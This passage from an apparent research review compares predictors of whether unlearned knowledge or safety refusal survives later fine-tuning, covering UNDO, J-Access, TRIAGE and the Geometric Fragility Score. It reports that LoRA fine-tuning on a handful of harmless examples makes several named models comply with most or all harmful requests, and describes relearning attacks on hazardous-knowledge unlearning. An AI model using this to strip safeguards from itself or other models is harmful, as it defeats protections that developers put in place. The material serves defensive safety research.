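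Leaks of the unlearned skill in a teacher's outputs do affect how easily its student can be retrained. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher. The RMU teacher's student was easier to retrain than the other students, though still harder to retrain than its teacher.

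Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. They call this method UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise of the size normally used to initialize a model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of that size. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the model. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computing power spent. The amount of noise mattered less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

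This resembles what Siddiqui and colleagues found in image classifiers, since general damage followed by repair protected both kinds of network. The result is also some of the best evidence for a predictor other than location, because the researchers deliberately varied the damage and recovery changed with it. But α controls how much of the old weights remains at the start of distillation, and the experiments don't show whether the final distance from the original weights would predict recovery as well.

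At its strongest settings, UNDO made models as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computing power as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO still takes far more computing power than ordinary unlearning, but it would add little for a developer who already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one.

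The results on WMDP were weaker. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and distilled it on data amounting to 0.015% of its original pretraining corpus. UNDO slowed relearning in seven kinds of attack, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation to repair the damage.

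### How the knowledge was first learned

A developer might also predict the outcome from the original training text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about fictitious people, varying only how the text presented the facts. They then applied gradient ascent and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to memorize the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the model's weights.

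The score is the area under a curve that plots retained knowledge against remaining forgotten knowledge, each scaled to its starting level. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, so unlearning was not selective. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on one set of 862 facts.

| How the training text presented the facts | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact in one sentence | 0.62 | 0.57 |
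| Three wordings of each fact to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings of each fact to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Facts to forget and keep mixed in one paragraph | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The same, with each fact in its own sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Repeating a fact in several wordings made it harder to remove selectively. Mixing it with other facts about the same person made selective removal nearly impossible, but putting each fact in a separate sentence mostly solved this. A third model and another unlearning method gave similar results. One explanation is that shared text produces entanglement, which Wybitul and colleagues linked to greater damage. However, Wu and colleagues did not examine the models' activations or weights.

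They also did not test relearning, so although the score predicts how selectively a fact can be removed, it may not predict how quickly the fact returns. In a toy experiment by Hu and colleagues, a pair of names returned only if the training text had repeated the pair, which suggests that training text could affect recovery too.

### Scores calculated before the attack

Developers would benefit most from a score that forecasts recovery before anyone attacks the model. Song and colleagues tested one called J-Access, which estimates how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is in an unlearned model. Across all the models they attacked, J-Access forecast the speed of recovery better than its extent. Its rank correlation was −0.70 with the number of steps needed and 0.35 with the amount of knowledge recovered. (A rank correlation of 1 or −1 means that the two rankings match exactly, in the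 same or the opposite order.)

The measurement also correlated with recovery within groups of models that had gone through the same unlearning method (0.45 or 0.71, depending on the version), so it did more than separate good methods from bad ones. Song and colleagues suggest that it can't predict which particular facts will return, because fine-tuning on a few facts may reopen a retrieval pathway that all the facts share.

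*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* scores how much unlearning changed the internal processing of the forgotten material in 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions with larger changes recovered more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). The paper measures recovery in percentage points regained, and a version that unlearning had barely changed had lost nothing to regain. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect how much each version had forgotten, which would make the score a poor predictor of durability. This could also explain why the result seems to contradict the finding on weight distance.

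For refusal, the nearest thing to a forecast comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*. Unlike the Overlap Score, which requires a finished fine-tuning run, their Geometric Fragility Score needs only the safety-trained model and its untuned predecessor. At each layer, the researchers find the direction v along which activations vary most in the safety-trained model relative to its predecessor. They then calculate

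$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,\lvert d_\ell\rvert\,\bigl(1-\lvert\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)\rvert\bigr)$$

where L is the number of layers and r is the refusal direction. The term d is the gap between the average harmful and harmless prompt along v, divided by the spread within the two groups. A layer halfway up the network with d = 0.4 and a cosine of 0.2 would add 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the score. If its cosine were 0.6, it would add only 0.08. A high score, meaning a more fragile model, therefore requires strong separation in late layers along directions other than the refusal direction. The sum also tends to grow with the number of layers, which complicates comparisons between models of different depth.

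The study covers 21 models, and its main ranking gives scores for 16 of them. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless instructions, then gave the models 50 harmful requests. The table shows how often they complied.

| Model | Score | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
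| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |

The main result is that Gemma, which had the lowest score of the five models that were safe at the start, complied least after training on 200 examples. This result depends entirely on Gemma. If the score were unrelated to fragility, the one exception among five models would still have the lowest score a fifth of the time. Gemma's advantage also appeared only at 200 examples. It complied with every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, and its compliance rate varied from 48% to 80% across three runs with 200.

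*SKIN-DEEP* does not report a rank correlation between the score and compliance after fine-tuning. Its published rank correlations, from 0.69 to 0.88, only compare different ways of weighting the layers. The figures for five examples give a correlation of 0.56 among the five initially safe models, but that is too few models to distinguish the correlation from chance.

Fine-tuning the three models that scored lower than Gemma in the ranking would have been a better test. One of them was Yi-1.5-9B. In the freezing experiments, a Yi model of the same version and size lost most of its refusal after training on 10 harmful examples. This gives little reason to think Yi-1.5-9B is unusually durable, although harmful examples are a stronger attack than harmless ones.

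### Comparing the predictors

| Predictor | When it is known | Behavior tested | Strongest relevant attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance (Siddiqui and colleagues) | After removal | Memory of unusual pictures | 10 passes over retained pictures, with up to 100 forgotten ones | Plots and new unlearning methods |
| Variance of the changed directions (Xiao and colleagues) | After removal | Hazardous knowledge, historical dates | 100 passes over 80% of the forgotten WMDP facts | Lower recovery than with random directions |
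| Starting weights (Lee, Foote and colleagues) | Before distillation | Korean, arithmetic, hazardous knowledge | 500 steps on forgotten material at several learning rates | More damage to the old weights, slower relearning |
| Form of the training text (Wu and colleagues) | Before removal | Fictitious facts | None | Predicts selective forgetting only |
| J-Access (Song and colleagues) | After removal | Fictitious facts | Fine-tuning on some forgotten facts | Rank correlation of −0.70 with steps needed |
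| Structural change (*TRIAGE*) | After removal | Hazardous knowledge | Fine-tuning with a modest budget | Rank correlation of 0.65 over 11 versions |
| Geometric Fragility Score (*SKIN-DEEP*) | Before fine-tuning | Refusal | 200 harmless examples | One model out of five |

Apart from starting weights, which a developer can choose, the predictors available earliest have the weakest evidence. The text-based predictor has not been tested against relearning, and the fragility score has been tested only against mild attacks. J-Access has the strongest reported correlation with the recovery budget, but a developer can calculate it only after unlearning, and the evidence for it comes from facts that the experimenters had inserted.

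Differences in the recovery tests also make the correlations hard to compare. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning can add information to a model that never saw the forget set, and results can vary with the format of the data. So a score might predict how well a model learns from the attacker's examples rather than how much it remembers.

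Distillation gives the clearest reason to doubt that location is necessary for durable removal, since it works without any information about where the knowledge is. Location could still be informative when a developer keeps the old weights. To test this, researchers would have to calculate weight distance, J-Access and the precision of the edit for the same unlearned models, attack them all, and check whether adding precision better predicts how easily the knowledge returns. The LACUNA models would suit this test because their planted locations are known, but the test would need many more unlearned versions than the four methods in the original comparison provide.
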